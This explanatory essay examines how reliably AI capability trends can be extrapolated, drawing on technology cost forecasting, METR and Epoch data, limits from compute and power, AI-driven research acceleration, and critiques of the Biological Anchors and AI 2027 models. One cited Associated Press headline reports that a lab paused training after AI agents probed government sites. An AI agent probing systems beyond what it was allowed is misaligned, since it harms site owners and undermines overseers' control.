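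To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond take the latest cost and extend the average yearly change over the past *m* years. The forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks will arrive, and because they are independent, their variance adds up in proportion to the number of years ahead, *t*. The forecaster will also have misjudged the drift, having seen only *m* yearly changes. That mistake repeats every year, so after *t* years it is *t* times as large, and its variance grows with *t*². Together they give

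error variance = *K*² × (*t* + *t*²/*m*)

where *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock. (The forecaster has to estimate *K* as well, for which the paper multiplies the formula by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3). This raises the errors at every distance by the same proportion.)

Suppose *m* = 6, meaning we have six yearly changes from seven years of costs. The expression in brackets is 1 + 1/6, or about 1.17, for a forecast one year ahead, and 10 + 100/6, or about 26.7, for a forecast ten years ahead. The ten-year variance is therefore about 23 times the one-year variance, and the typical error, which is the square root of the variance, is about 4.8 times as large. More than half of the ten-year variance comes from misjudging the drift. With unlimited past data, that part would disappear, and the typical error at ten years would be only about 3.2 times the error at one year.

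These errors are measured in logarithms, so making an error 4.8 times as large means raising the factor by which the forecast is off to the power of 4.8. For a slow, steady technology, the result is tolerable, since a typical error of 10% after one year becomes 58% after ten. But if forecasts for a technology are typically off by a factor of two after one year, they will be off by a factor of about 27 after ten.

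Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hiding everything after a certain year in each cost record and forecasting the hidden part from the six years before it. This gave them 6,391 forecasts, reaching up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as in the simple model. This is apparently because good and bad years tend to come in runs, so shocks cancel out less often. Allowing for this raises the ratio in the example above from 4.8 to about 6.3, though the adjusted formula is only approximate with so few years of data.

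In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted. Few of the records were long enough to test this properly, so it may not be a general rule.

Farmer and Lafond's test probably makes trend extrapolation look somewhat more reliable than it is. They used each technology's whole record to decide whether its cost had clearly fallen, and they dropped 13 technologies that didn't meet that standard, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. A forecaster in the 1970s could not have known to leave out nuclear power. The 6,391 forecasts therefore measure how well trends continue in technologies that turned out to keep improving.

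### Where extending a trend has worked

Farmer and Lafond also forecast the future price of solar panels. They started from 82 cents per watt in 2013 and expected the price to keep falling by about 10% a year, with a 5% chance that it would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013. Their method gives a central forecast of about 30 cents for 2023, with a typical error of a factor of two in either direction. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, put the 2023 price at $260 per kilowatt, or 26 cents per watt. The papers use dollars of different years, which changes the comparison by a few cents at most. This is a very good result for a method that uses no information about how solar panels work.

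Forecasters with more elaborate methods often did worse. Baumgärtner and Farmer say that integrated assessment models, the large simulations of energy, economy and climate behind many of the scenarios in UN climate reports, used to substantially overestimate the future cost of renewable energy, while forecasts from past costs did quite well. The models have since improved, but 85% of the roughly 570 scenarios that Baumgärtner and Farmer checked still had higher investment costs for solar power than the pair's own median forecast. Several assumed less solar capacity in 2040 than the world already has. According to Farmer and Lafond, experts underestimated the cost of nuclear power in the United States by about a factor of three for several decades. Farmer co-wrote both papers and helped to develop the method they favour, so an independent comparison would carry more weight.

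Extending the trend in a total cost can mislead when its parts fall at different rates, as they do for wind power. The cost of turbines has fallen by about 4% a year since 1980, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen. As turbines get cheaper, these other costs make up more of the total, and the total falls more slowly. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind power to approach a minimum of about $35 per megawatt-hour. Both parts of the cost of solar power have been falling by about 12% a year, so they expect it to keep getting cheaper, to about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050. Extending the trend in total cost would therefore be about right for solar but too optimistic for wind.

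The forecaster also has to decide what drives the trend. Under *Moore's law*, in its general form, costs fall by a constant percentage each year. Under *Wright's law*, they fall by a constant percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. The two give the same forecast as long as production grows exponentially, so past data can hardly distinguish them. Their forecasts differ when production slows. Baumgärtner and Farmer's forecast of $8 for solar power in 2050 uses Moore's law, while Wright's law gives $12 to $15 in plausible scenarios for cutting emissions.

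Growth in production will have to slow at some point. If solar and wind power kept growing at their current exponential rates, they would provide all the world's useful energy by around 2036. Farmer and Lafond had already suspected that production strays from exponential growth more often than cost does. A forecaster who defends an AI trend by citing the success of cost forecasts should therefore check whether the trend depends on something that has to keep expanding, such as spending on computers.

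### Why AI trends are harder to extend

METR's series starts only in 2019, but that alone doesn't rule out extending it. Farmer and Lafond had 34 years of solar prices, but they did most of their testing with only six years of data, and the formula still described the errors reasonably well. A short record makes a forecast less precise, and a forecaster who uses only the data since 2024 has an even shorter one. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January release, METR's first sign of faster growth in 2024 rested on just six data points.

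METR's unit of measurement is also less stable than a kilowatt-hour, which is the same every year, because METR has to keep changing its tasks. Farmer and Lafond had a similar problem with televisions, which improved so much that prices from different decades are hard to compare. METR's January update shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, which raises a ten-year forecast more than fiftyfold.

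AI has also been improving faster than anything in the cost data, where the fastest technology, DNA sequencing, became about 2.3 times cheaper each year. METR's time horizon has grown by a factor of about 3.6 a year since 2019, even on the slowest of the three trend lines. Among the 53 technologies, those that improved faster also had larger shocks. The relationship was fairly regular, with a typical shock of about 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly drift. Farmer and Lafond don't know why, but they suggest that technologies offering faster progress may be riskier investments.

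If AI followed the same rule, its typical yearly shock would be a factor of about 2.7. A ten-year forecast of the time horizon based on six yearly changes would then typically be off by a factor of about 170, and models would reach the predicted level about four years early or late. If good and bad years clustered as they did in the cost data, the error would be more than five years.

This calculation is rough because it applies a rule about costs to a measure of ability, and to a growth rate well beyond any in the data. METR's series has so far been steadier than such large shocks would suggest, so four years may be too pessimistic. But the calculation also assumes that the drift never changes, and there are signs that it has changed for AI.

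In 2025 METR found that growth between 2023 and 2025 matched growth since 2019 to within 11%. Even that difference compounds to a factor of almost four over ten years. By January 2026, with newer models and different tasks, growth since 2023 was 50% faster than growth since 2019. Anthropic's internal index has also begun to rise nearly twice as fast. According to Infobae, METR attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of that number. It also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later speed-up look larger than it was.

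In Farmer and Lafond's tests, forecasts improved as they used more years of data, up to 16 yearly changes, the longest period they could test properly. That is what one would expect if each technology's drift stays the same. Nobody knows whether older data also improve AI forecasts. If growth changed in 2023 or 2024, data from 2019 pull the estimate towards a rate that no longer applies. If it didn't, a forecaster who starts in 2024 discards most of the record and extends a short period when growth was fast by chance.

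## Can past data show whether growth will continue, slow down or speed up?

A forecaster who extends a straight line on a logarithmic chart assumes that the doubling time will stay the same, whichever starting year they pick. Growth might instead level off, or each doubling might take less time than the one before. All three kinds of growth look nearly the same in their early stages.

### The start of an S-curve

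Forecasters usually describe growth that levels off with a *logistic curve*, or S-curve:

*L*(*t*) = *C* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*)))

Here *C* is the ceiling, *r* is the growth rate at the start, and *m* is the time at which the curve reaches half the ceiling. Long before *m*, the curve almost coincides with an ordinary exponential,

*E*(*t*) = *C* × e^(*r*(*t* − *m*))

Putting the second formula into the first gives

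*L* = *E* / (1 + *E*/*C*)

When the exponential reaches a tenth of the ceiling, the logistic curve is at *E*/1.1, about 9% lower. The table starts at that point and shows both curves over the next ten years for a quantity that doubles every year in its early phase.

| Years later | Exponential, as a multiple of the ceiling | Logistic curve, as a multiple of the ceiling | Exponential divided by logistic |
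|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.62 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 6.4 | 0.86 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 102 | 0.99 | 103 |

METR's data is too imprecise to show a 9% gap between exponential growth and growth that levels off at a ceiling, since the upper end of the interval for a single model can be 13 times the lower end. Slightly lowering the exponential's growth rate would remove most of the gap anyway. If the ceiling were ten times higher, the gap would be only 1%, so a forecaster can't work out the ceiling from the data.

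Watching the doubling time doesn't help much either. At the start of the table, the logistic curve's growth rate has fallen by 9%, so a doubling time of 131 days would have risen to 144, well inside METR's confidence interval. The slowdown becomes obvious near half the ceiling, where the growth rate has halved, but at METR's pace the curve takes another 14 months to get there.

### Doublings that keep getting shorter

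Growth is *superexponential* if the doubling time itself keeps shrinking. Suppose the first doubling takes *d* days and each one after that takes 10% less time than the last. The total time for all the doublings is

*d* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = *d* / (1 − 0.9) = 10*d*

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the first doubling time. If the first takes 131 days, the hundredth would take less than six minutes, and the quantity would become infinite in about three years and seven months.

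Training a model or building a chip factory takes far longer than that, so the formula must stop applying before it reaches infinity. It may still describe the next few doublings well. Anyone who uses it to forecast ten years ahead needs to say what will end the acceleration, because the formula includes nothing that could.

With shrinking doubling times, too, the early data look like ordinary exponential growth. The first three doublings take 355 days, so the quantity grows eightfold in that time, compared with about 6.5-fold at a constant doubling time of 131 days. METR's measurements are too uncertain to distinguish these results, even though the curve with shrinking doubling times reaches infinity within four years and the other never does. Some detailed AI forecasting models assume shrinking doubling times, and this assumption strongly affects the dates they produce.

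### The break of 2024

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) illustrates how hard it is to recognise a change of pace. It covers a longer period than any single test, since models tend to reach the top of a test within one to three years. If some models have taken both an old test and a newer one, Epoch AI can estimate how much harder the newer one is and put both on a common scale. The first version combined nearly 40 tests, and Epoch AI added seven more in July, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

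Epoch AI used the same sort of scale for a separate mathematics index, and its formula shows how this works. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the results at once. Epoch AI then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Lewis compares the ECI to IQ, because the size of a point depends on the assumptions of the model behind it.

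The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. According to Epoch AI, that is an acceleration of 90%, and growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Over ten years, the slower rate would add about 80 points and the faster rate about 150. That 70-point difference is three and a half times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

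Both speed-ups roughly coincided with the arrival of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. Companies train them largely by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries a task and gets a reward for succeeding.

A forecaster in early 2025 had very few results to work with. In Epoch AI's table of record-setting models, o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024 and o1 scored 142.7 in December, a pace of 23 points a year. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 at the end of March 2025, a pace of 7 points a year since o1, about the same as before the break. The uncertainty ranges of the last two scores overlap. The forecaster could have argued from these three models either that the pace of progress had tripled or that it had returned to its earlier rate.

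There was also a good reason to expect the faster growth to end. A company can easily multiply a small budget item by ten, but not one that already takes up half the budget. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounted for a sizeable share of spending on compute. Todd says he often put his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was sensible given the evidence he had, but his forecasts were too slow because the frontier has since kept rising at about 14 points a year.

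With another year of data, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, on four measures of AI ability. It fitted each curve to the earlier results and checked how well the curve predicted the later ones, mainly over the following six months.

A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best overall on the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several curves that keep accelerating also did well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the growth rate. A single straight line fitted best on the fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. However, Epoch AI had only about a year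 of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

A six-month test can't show whether growth will continue, slow down or speed up over ten years. Suppose one forecaster expects the ECI to rise by 14 points a year indefinitely, and another expects the yearly rate to start at 14 and go up by one point every year. Their forecasts differ by 50 points after ten years but by only an eighth of a point after six months, and Epoch AI's uncertainty range for a single model is several points wide.

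### Money, chips, power and data

If the shape of the curve doesn't show where growth is heading, a forecaster can look at what has driven the growth and ask how long that can last. Much of it has come from training models with more computation. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that training compute had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, but they say that data on more recent models are scarce.

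If training compute grows fivefold each year for ten years, it multiplies by 5^10, or about ten million. If a dollar also buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, compute becomes 29 times cheaper over the decade. The cost of a training run would then rise from $1 billion today to about $340 trillion, nearly three times the world's current yearly output of roughly $120 trillion. With fourfold growth, it would rise to $36 trillion. The cost would pass 1% of current world output after about five and a half years with fivefold growth and nearly seven years with fourfold growth.

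Chip supply could limit growth before money does. Cunningham and colleagues cite another Epoch AI estimate, from 2026, that the world's total AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year, its share of that capacity rises by about half each year. If the largest run uses 1% of the total today, the largest run in ten years would need 64%, assuming both take the same amount of time.

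Even 3.3-fold annual growth can't last ten years without a huge improvement in efficiency, because it would multiply computing capacity by about 150,000. If the amount of computing chips do per unit of electricity grew 1.4-fold each year, they would still need about 5,300 times as much power after ten years. If they used just 0.1% of the world's electricity today, that would be more than five times the current supply. Local opposition is already getting in the way of construction. Cunningham and colleagues report that The Economist counted at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026.

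AI companies' revenue, which pays for part of this, has been growing faster every year. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives growth of 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and a yearly rate of 8 times in the part of 2026 he had data for. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and he points out that total growth may look superexponential because Anthropic was becoming a larger share of the total.

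Combined growth can speed up even when each part grows at a constant rate. Suppose one company earns 100 and triples its revenue each year, while another earns 10 and multiplies its revenue by ten each year. Their combined revenue rises by factors of 3.6, 4.8 and 6.7 in the first three years. The yearly factor then keeps rising and levels off near ten, without any feedback.

Tenfold growth can't last long either. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, and if that grew eightfold a year, it would exceed today's world output in about three and a half years. That limit could rise, because AI might make the economy larger and so provide more money to buy chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this feedback loop in their model but expect it to work more slowly than AI's effect on research.

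People disagree more about data. Cunningham and colleagues quote Beren Millidge's claim that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". Data progress includes better filtering of training text and better exercises for reinforcement learning. They think filtering brings a one-time gain, but companies may be able to keep producing exercises, perhaps with AI's help. They also cite a study that found most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. If so, data need not run out.

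The growth of training compute will almost certainly slow within ten years. AI progress may slow less, because it also depends on better algorithms. Forecasters combine the two as *effective compute*, the amount of computation multiplied by the gains in algorithmic efficiency. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold. If compute then stopped growing and efficiency kept tripling, progress measured by the logarithm of effective compute would continue at about 40% of its former speed.

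Even 40% may be too optimistic, because some algorithms only help in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability equals compute times the smaller of compute and algorithmic efficiency. If compute stays at 100, better algorithms raise capability until efficiency also reaches 100 and capability reaches 10,000. Further improvements then add nothing. Researchers also need compute to test ideas. By one estimate, about 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model.

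### Walls that AI has already passed

In a 2025 lecture reported by R&D World, Gary Marcus called *scaling laws*, the regular improvement of models as they get more data and compute, "empirical observations, like Moore's Law", and added that Moore's Law ran out. As evidence, he cited Meta's Llama 4, which he said "fell off the curve", and GPT-5, which he found "just okay".

GPT-5 is a poor example of a trend running out, though Marcus is right that no law of nature keeps the trend going. Between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August, METR's time horizon grew at a rate of about one doubling every 137 days, almost exactly the pace since 2023. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) makes a similar point about the whole year. While people spent much of 2025 discussing whether AI was slowing down, the longest 50% time horizon on METR's original tasks rose from 41 minutes to 2 hours 53 minutes.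 Those tasks gave GPT-5 a shorter horizon than METR's enlarged set of January 2026 does. Transformer suggests that most users didn't notice the progress because older models already answered their everyday questions well enough, and the gains were mostly in programming.

One method can also reach a real limit without stopping the overall trend, because another method may take over. Progress sped up when companies began to rely on reinforcement learning in 2024, although gains from the earlier stage of training had become harder to see. An exponential trend can consist of many S-curves, one for each method. If each method improves results tenfold before it runs out, and a new one arrives every two years, results improve about 3.2 times a year in the long run. If the next method takes four years to arrive, growth over that period averages only about 1.8 times a year.

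Past predictions that AI progress would stall have failed, which is a good reason to distrust the next one. It is a weaker reason to expect another ten years of growth, because even a trend that eventually stops will first outlast any premature predictions of its end. Calculations of how much money and electricity further growth would require also differ from most of those predictions, because they don't depend on anyone's view of what language models can learn.

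### AI that speeds up AI research

Growth could speed up even as inputs become scarce if AI takes over more of the work of improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong this effect would have to be to cause a *self-sustaining acceleration*, which they define as AI progress that keeps getting faster without growth in outside inputs such as researchers or training compute.

Their feedback loop has three steps. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort leads to better algorithms. The strength of each step is an *elasticity*, the percentage by which the output rises when the input rises by 1%. Growth accelerates if the product of the three elasticities is more than one and stays exponential if it is exactly one. If the product is less than one, growth slows down unless people keep adding inputs.

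Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate this, measuring capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Research effort and algorithmic efficiency both seem to have tripled each year, so 1% more effort has come with about 1% more efficiency. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points. To keep the loop going, those 0.065 points must add at least 1% to research effort, which means a full point must add at least about 15%.

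To see whether it does, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume AI gave engineers no real help at the start of that period. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, well below the 15% threshold, which would have required a more than ninefold gain. Staff probably overestimated their gain, too.

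This result depends heavily on one uncertain input. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency across all stages of training grows tenfold a year, not threefold. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold drops to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. Research effort has probably grown faster too, which would raise the threshold again. Cunningham and colleagues also think each point now adds more to research than it used to, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

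METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic has the best direct evidence on this question. Its main estimate, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other sources of error, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change.

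With Claude Mythos Preview, it was again hard to tell a one-off jump from a lasting change in pace. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that Mythos was a one-off jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. METR had access to newer, unreleased Anthropic models, and a one-off jump no longer fits the data when those are included. Epoch AI's index of public models from all companies still follows a straight line. For now, outsiders have to rely on METR for evidence of a second acceleration.

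It's harder to know how much of the speed-up comes from AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the most capable internal model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. According to Infobae, METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally fast. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the amount of code that Anthropic's staff merge each day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He calculates that AI coding tools have more than doubled each researcher's output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, but some of his colleagues disagree.

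Sceptics can point to older industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, where economists have found that ideas get harder to find, so steady progress has required ever more researchers. AI may also speed up only part of the work. If training a model has two parts that cost the same, and AI makes only one of them a thousand times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half. Progress looks like the start of an explosion while the first part is getting cheaper, then stalls until somebody improves the second. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and think it likely.

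They also consider that AI progress might speed up only in some areas, because AI improves fastest at tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. METR's estimate for Anthropic covers only well-specified tasks like these. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR found no sign of a shortage of computing power or data holding Anthropic back. That finding covers only the next 12 months, and METR isn't confident in it, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the 11 weeks of work. Nobody has comparable evidence about 2030 or 2036.

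### When people decide to slow down

Companies and governments can also change the trend on purpose. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September, it announced a broader pause and said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it, The Indian Express reports.

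A short pause hardly affects a ten-year forecast. If a quantity doubles every 131 days and growth stops for two weeks, its level in 2036 will be about 7% lower and it will reach every later threshold two weeks late. A two-year pause would make the level almost 50 times lower and delay those dates by two years. These figures assume that growth resumes at its old rate. If researchers keep working on algorithms during a pause in training, they may make up some of the lost time.

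A lasting slowdown in growth causes a much larger forecast error. If governments or companies slowed growth so that the doubling time rose from 131 to 262 days and stayed there, the level after ten years would be about 1/16,000 of the forecast.

Companies may also keep training models without releasing them. METR's report covers three models that Anthropic finished between July and October 2026 but had not released. If models are plotted by release date, such a delay looks like a slowdown even though progress inside the company has continued. The capability data since 2019 include no long, industry-wide pause, so a forecaster has to judge the chance of one from politics and what the companies do.

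## Why have detailed forecasting models needed large corrections?

Some forecasters go beyond extending a single curve. They estimate each factor they think drives AI progress, such as spending on chips, better algorithms and AI's own help with research, and calculate a date from those estimates. Two of the best-known attempts needed large corrections, in opposite directions. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report put the median date for human-level AI in the early 2050s, and a similar model with newer numbers gives about 2030. The models behind *AI 2027* gave 2027 or 2028 when they were published in April 2025. Within nine months, two of the people behind them had delayed their own median dates for AGI by about three years.

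### How Biological Anchors worked

Cotra, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to know when we will have *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains her method, which goes roughly like this:

1. Estimate how much computation the human brain does.
2. Estimate how much computation it would take today to train a neural network that does as much. The answer is enormous.
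3. Reduce that requirement over time, because better algorithms need less computation for the same result.
4. Project how much computation AI companies will be able to use, and find the year in which it meets the requirement.

Nobody knew the right answer to step 2, so Cotra made several estimates, the "anchors" of the title, and took a weighted average. Some were based on the human brain, with different assumptions about how far ahead an AI would need to plan, from seconds to years. Another was based on the total computation done by all animal brains over the course of evolution.

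Scott Alexander revisited the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He also wrote the story in *AI 2027*, so he has a stake in how people judge such models. He thinks most of Cotra's framework has held up, since AI did improve largely through more computation. In his view, even the strange anchors did little harm, because the highest and lowest cancelled out. He argues that the date was wrong because effective compute grew much faster than Cotra expected.

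### Why the growth rate mattered so much

If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, the time it takes to grow by *n* orders of magnitude (factors of ten) is

*n* / log₁₀(*g*) years

According to Alexander, Cotra's forecast required effective compute to grow about a trillionfold. He says she expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold. Counting from 2020, a trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second, so it would arrive in 2032 instead of 2042.

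Alexander blames most of the error on Cotra's underestimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the measured figure is about 200%, or a tripling. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* gives the same rate, reporting that better training techniques and data make models three times cheaper to develop each year.

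Cotra had based her number mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a leading model from 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. The computation required had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year.

She then lowered the figure. Researchers can work directly on a narrow, well-defined test, she reasoned, but not on a transformative AI that doesn't exist yet. Such an AI might also need progress on several separate problems, such as vision and movement. These arguments were sensible, but she should have raised the figure instead. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that algorithmic progress can look ten times as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones, such as matching AlexNet, where researchers have already made the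 obvious improvements.

Using the study's figure unchanged would have shortened the 22-year wait only to about 18 years, while efficiency that triples each year would have shortened it to 13. Relying on the study therefore caused more than half of this error, and Cotra's adjustment caused the rest. She had warned readers that, of the four main parts of her model, the efficiency forecast was the one she had "spent the least time thinking about".

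### What the report card changed

In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's approach. He asked how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to all of them. His best guess, according to the abstract published by Open Philanthropy, was that this would take 10,000 times as much effective compute. He also included a feedback loop in which AI attracts more investment and speeds up research as it automates more tasks, which leads to better AI. Alexander gives the resulting median as 2043.

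Two years later, John Crox reran Davidson's model with newer data in *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), the assessment on which Alexander bases his account. Crox's growth rates differ from Alexander's, at about 2.5-fold a year in Davidson's original model and about 12-fold a year as measured. Alexander also uses 3.6 for the measured growth of computation excluding algorithmic improvements, which may explain why the number appears in both places.

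| Yearly growth of effective compute | Where the figure comes from | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Davidson's model, according to Crox | 30 |
| 3.6-fold | Cotra's and Davidson's expectation, according to Alexander | 22 |
| 10.7-fold | Measured, according to Alexander | 12 |
| 12-fold | Measured, according to Crox | 11 |

Crox's figures give a larger correction, with algorithms accounting for less of it. The settings he lists for Davidson's model imply that algorithmic efficiency grew by about a quarter each year and physical computation roughly doubled, whereas measured computation grew four- to fivefold. Davidson was therefore too low by a factor of more than two for both, and the two errors multiplied.

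The table also assumes constant growth, but Davidson's model does not. He capped the share of the world's computing hardware that companies could devote to training. With his original settings, the computation used for training grew by only about 25% a year after about 2029.

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers. But faster growth explains only part of that change, because Crox also lowered the amount of effective compute that full automation requires. He reports what each change does to the date when AI could do all the economic tasks that people did in 2020:

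| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| Faster growth only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox then allowed for slower growth as training runs become harder to afford. His central scenario reaches full automation in 2027 or 2028, his aggressive one in 2026 and his conservative one in 2035, with a mean of 2030.

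Lowering the requirement had the larger effect of the two changes, but the evidence for it is weaker. Davidson had assumed that full automation requires 10³⁶ operations using 2022 algorithms. Crox cut this by a factor of 5,000, to 2 × 10³². He judged that the AI of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, then added Davidson's estimate of how much more effective compute the remaining tasks would need. He admits that this change is the more debatable one, and that the date would shift substantially if the true figure were 0.25% or 15%.

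These results count against Alexander's claim that errors in the requirement hardly matter. Growing by a factor of 5,000 takes more than nine years at 2.5-fold annual growth but only three and a half at 12-fold. If a model assumes slow growth, a wrong estimate of the requirement can therefore move the date by a decade.

The growth rates have been measured, so we can say with some confidence that Cotra and Davidson set them too low. We can't yet check their dates the same way, because nobody has observed full automation. Alexander thinks 2030 looks right because it matches what other forecasters now expect. The measured rate of algorithmic progress may also need correcting. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Cunningham and colleagues' higher estimate, and computation grows 3.6-fold, the wait for a trillionfold increase in the two combined falls to less than eight years.

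### What Cotra's critics got right

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, rejected Cotra's whole method. He didn't trust the anchors, and he argued that if existing methods wouldn't succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably discover better ones first, making her calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten credits him for expecting AI before the 2050s but notes that the new method he expected hasn't appeared; progress came from the existing approach.

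*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* (2026) replies that reasoning models are the new method. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. That is a real change in how AI improves, and Cotra's model did not include it. But one reader of the post estimates the benefit at about two years of progress, because the extra computation that reasoning models use for each answer soon costs more than hiring a person. If that is right, reasoning models explain only a small part of a twenty-year correction.

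The post has a better argument about the anchors. Multiplying rough guesses can give a useful estimate, but only if every guess is relevant to the answer. If five relevant guesses are each typically off by a factor of two, some will be too high and others too low, so their product will typically be off by a factor of about 2^√5, or less than five. That is good enough for many purposes. But if the computation in nematode brains is irrelevant to AI, averaging it with other anchors doesn't improve the average, even if an equally irrelevant anchor happens to cancel it out. Crox's version supports this criticism to some extent. He estimated the requirement from what current AI could do, and his answer was thousands of times lower than Davidson's.

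The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist thought Cotra's model amounted to an assumption that Moore's law would continue, but this turned out not to matter much. Nostalgebraist also pointed out, almost in passing, that the estimate of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image recognition, and complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things. According to Alexander, that estimate contained the largest error. It is easier to find a weak estimate than to know whether it is too high or too low, though, and nostalgebraist only advised readers to trust the forecast less.

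Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, correctly predicted that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, using two more years of data than she had. He also explained that her forecast was too confident because it gave important quantities, such as algorithmic efficiency, a single value instead of a range that could change over time. Since the model fixed growth in algorithmic efficiency at 30% a year, no simulation could test a rate of 200%. This helps explain why the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that forecasters now consider most plausible.

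Some critics also suspect that if Cotra's model had produced an AGI date of 2030, she would have adjusted something else to avoid it, because most readers in 2020 would have found that date absurd. Alexander doubts this, because she had little room to choose when only one study of algorithmic progress was suitable. The critics answer that she could have reached an earlier date in other ways, since in 2022 she moved her median to 2040 through about five other changes. Outsiders can't settle the question, but it is a reason to be wary of any complicated model whose result matches what its audience already believes.

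### How the AI 2027 models worked

Daniel Kokotajlo thought highly of Cotra's framework but, according to *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors*, replaced her biological anchors with his own estimate of the computation AGI needs. His median forecast moved from around 2050 in early 2020 to about 2030 by November of that year. When he and his colleagues wrote *AI 2027*, they wanted a concrete story as well as a date. Eli Lifland, one of the team, said in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026) that they knew of no good scenario that tried to play events all the way through.

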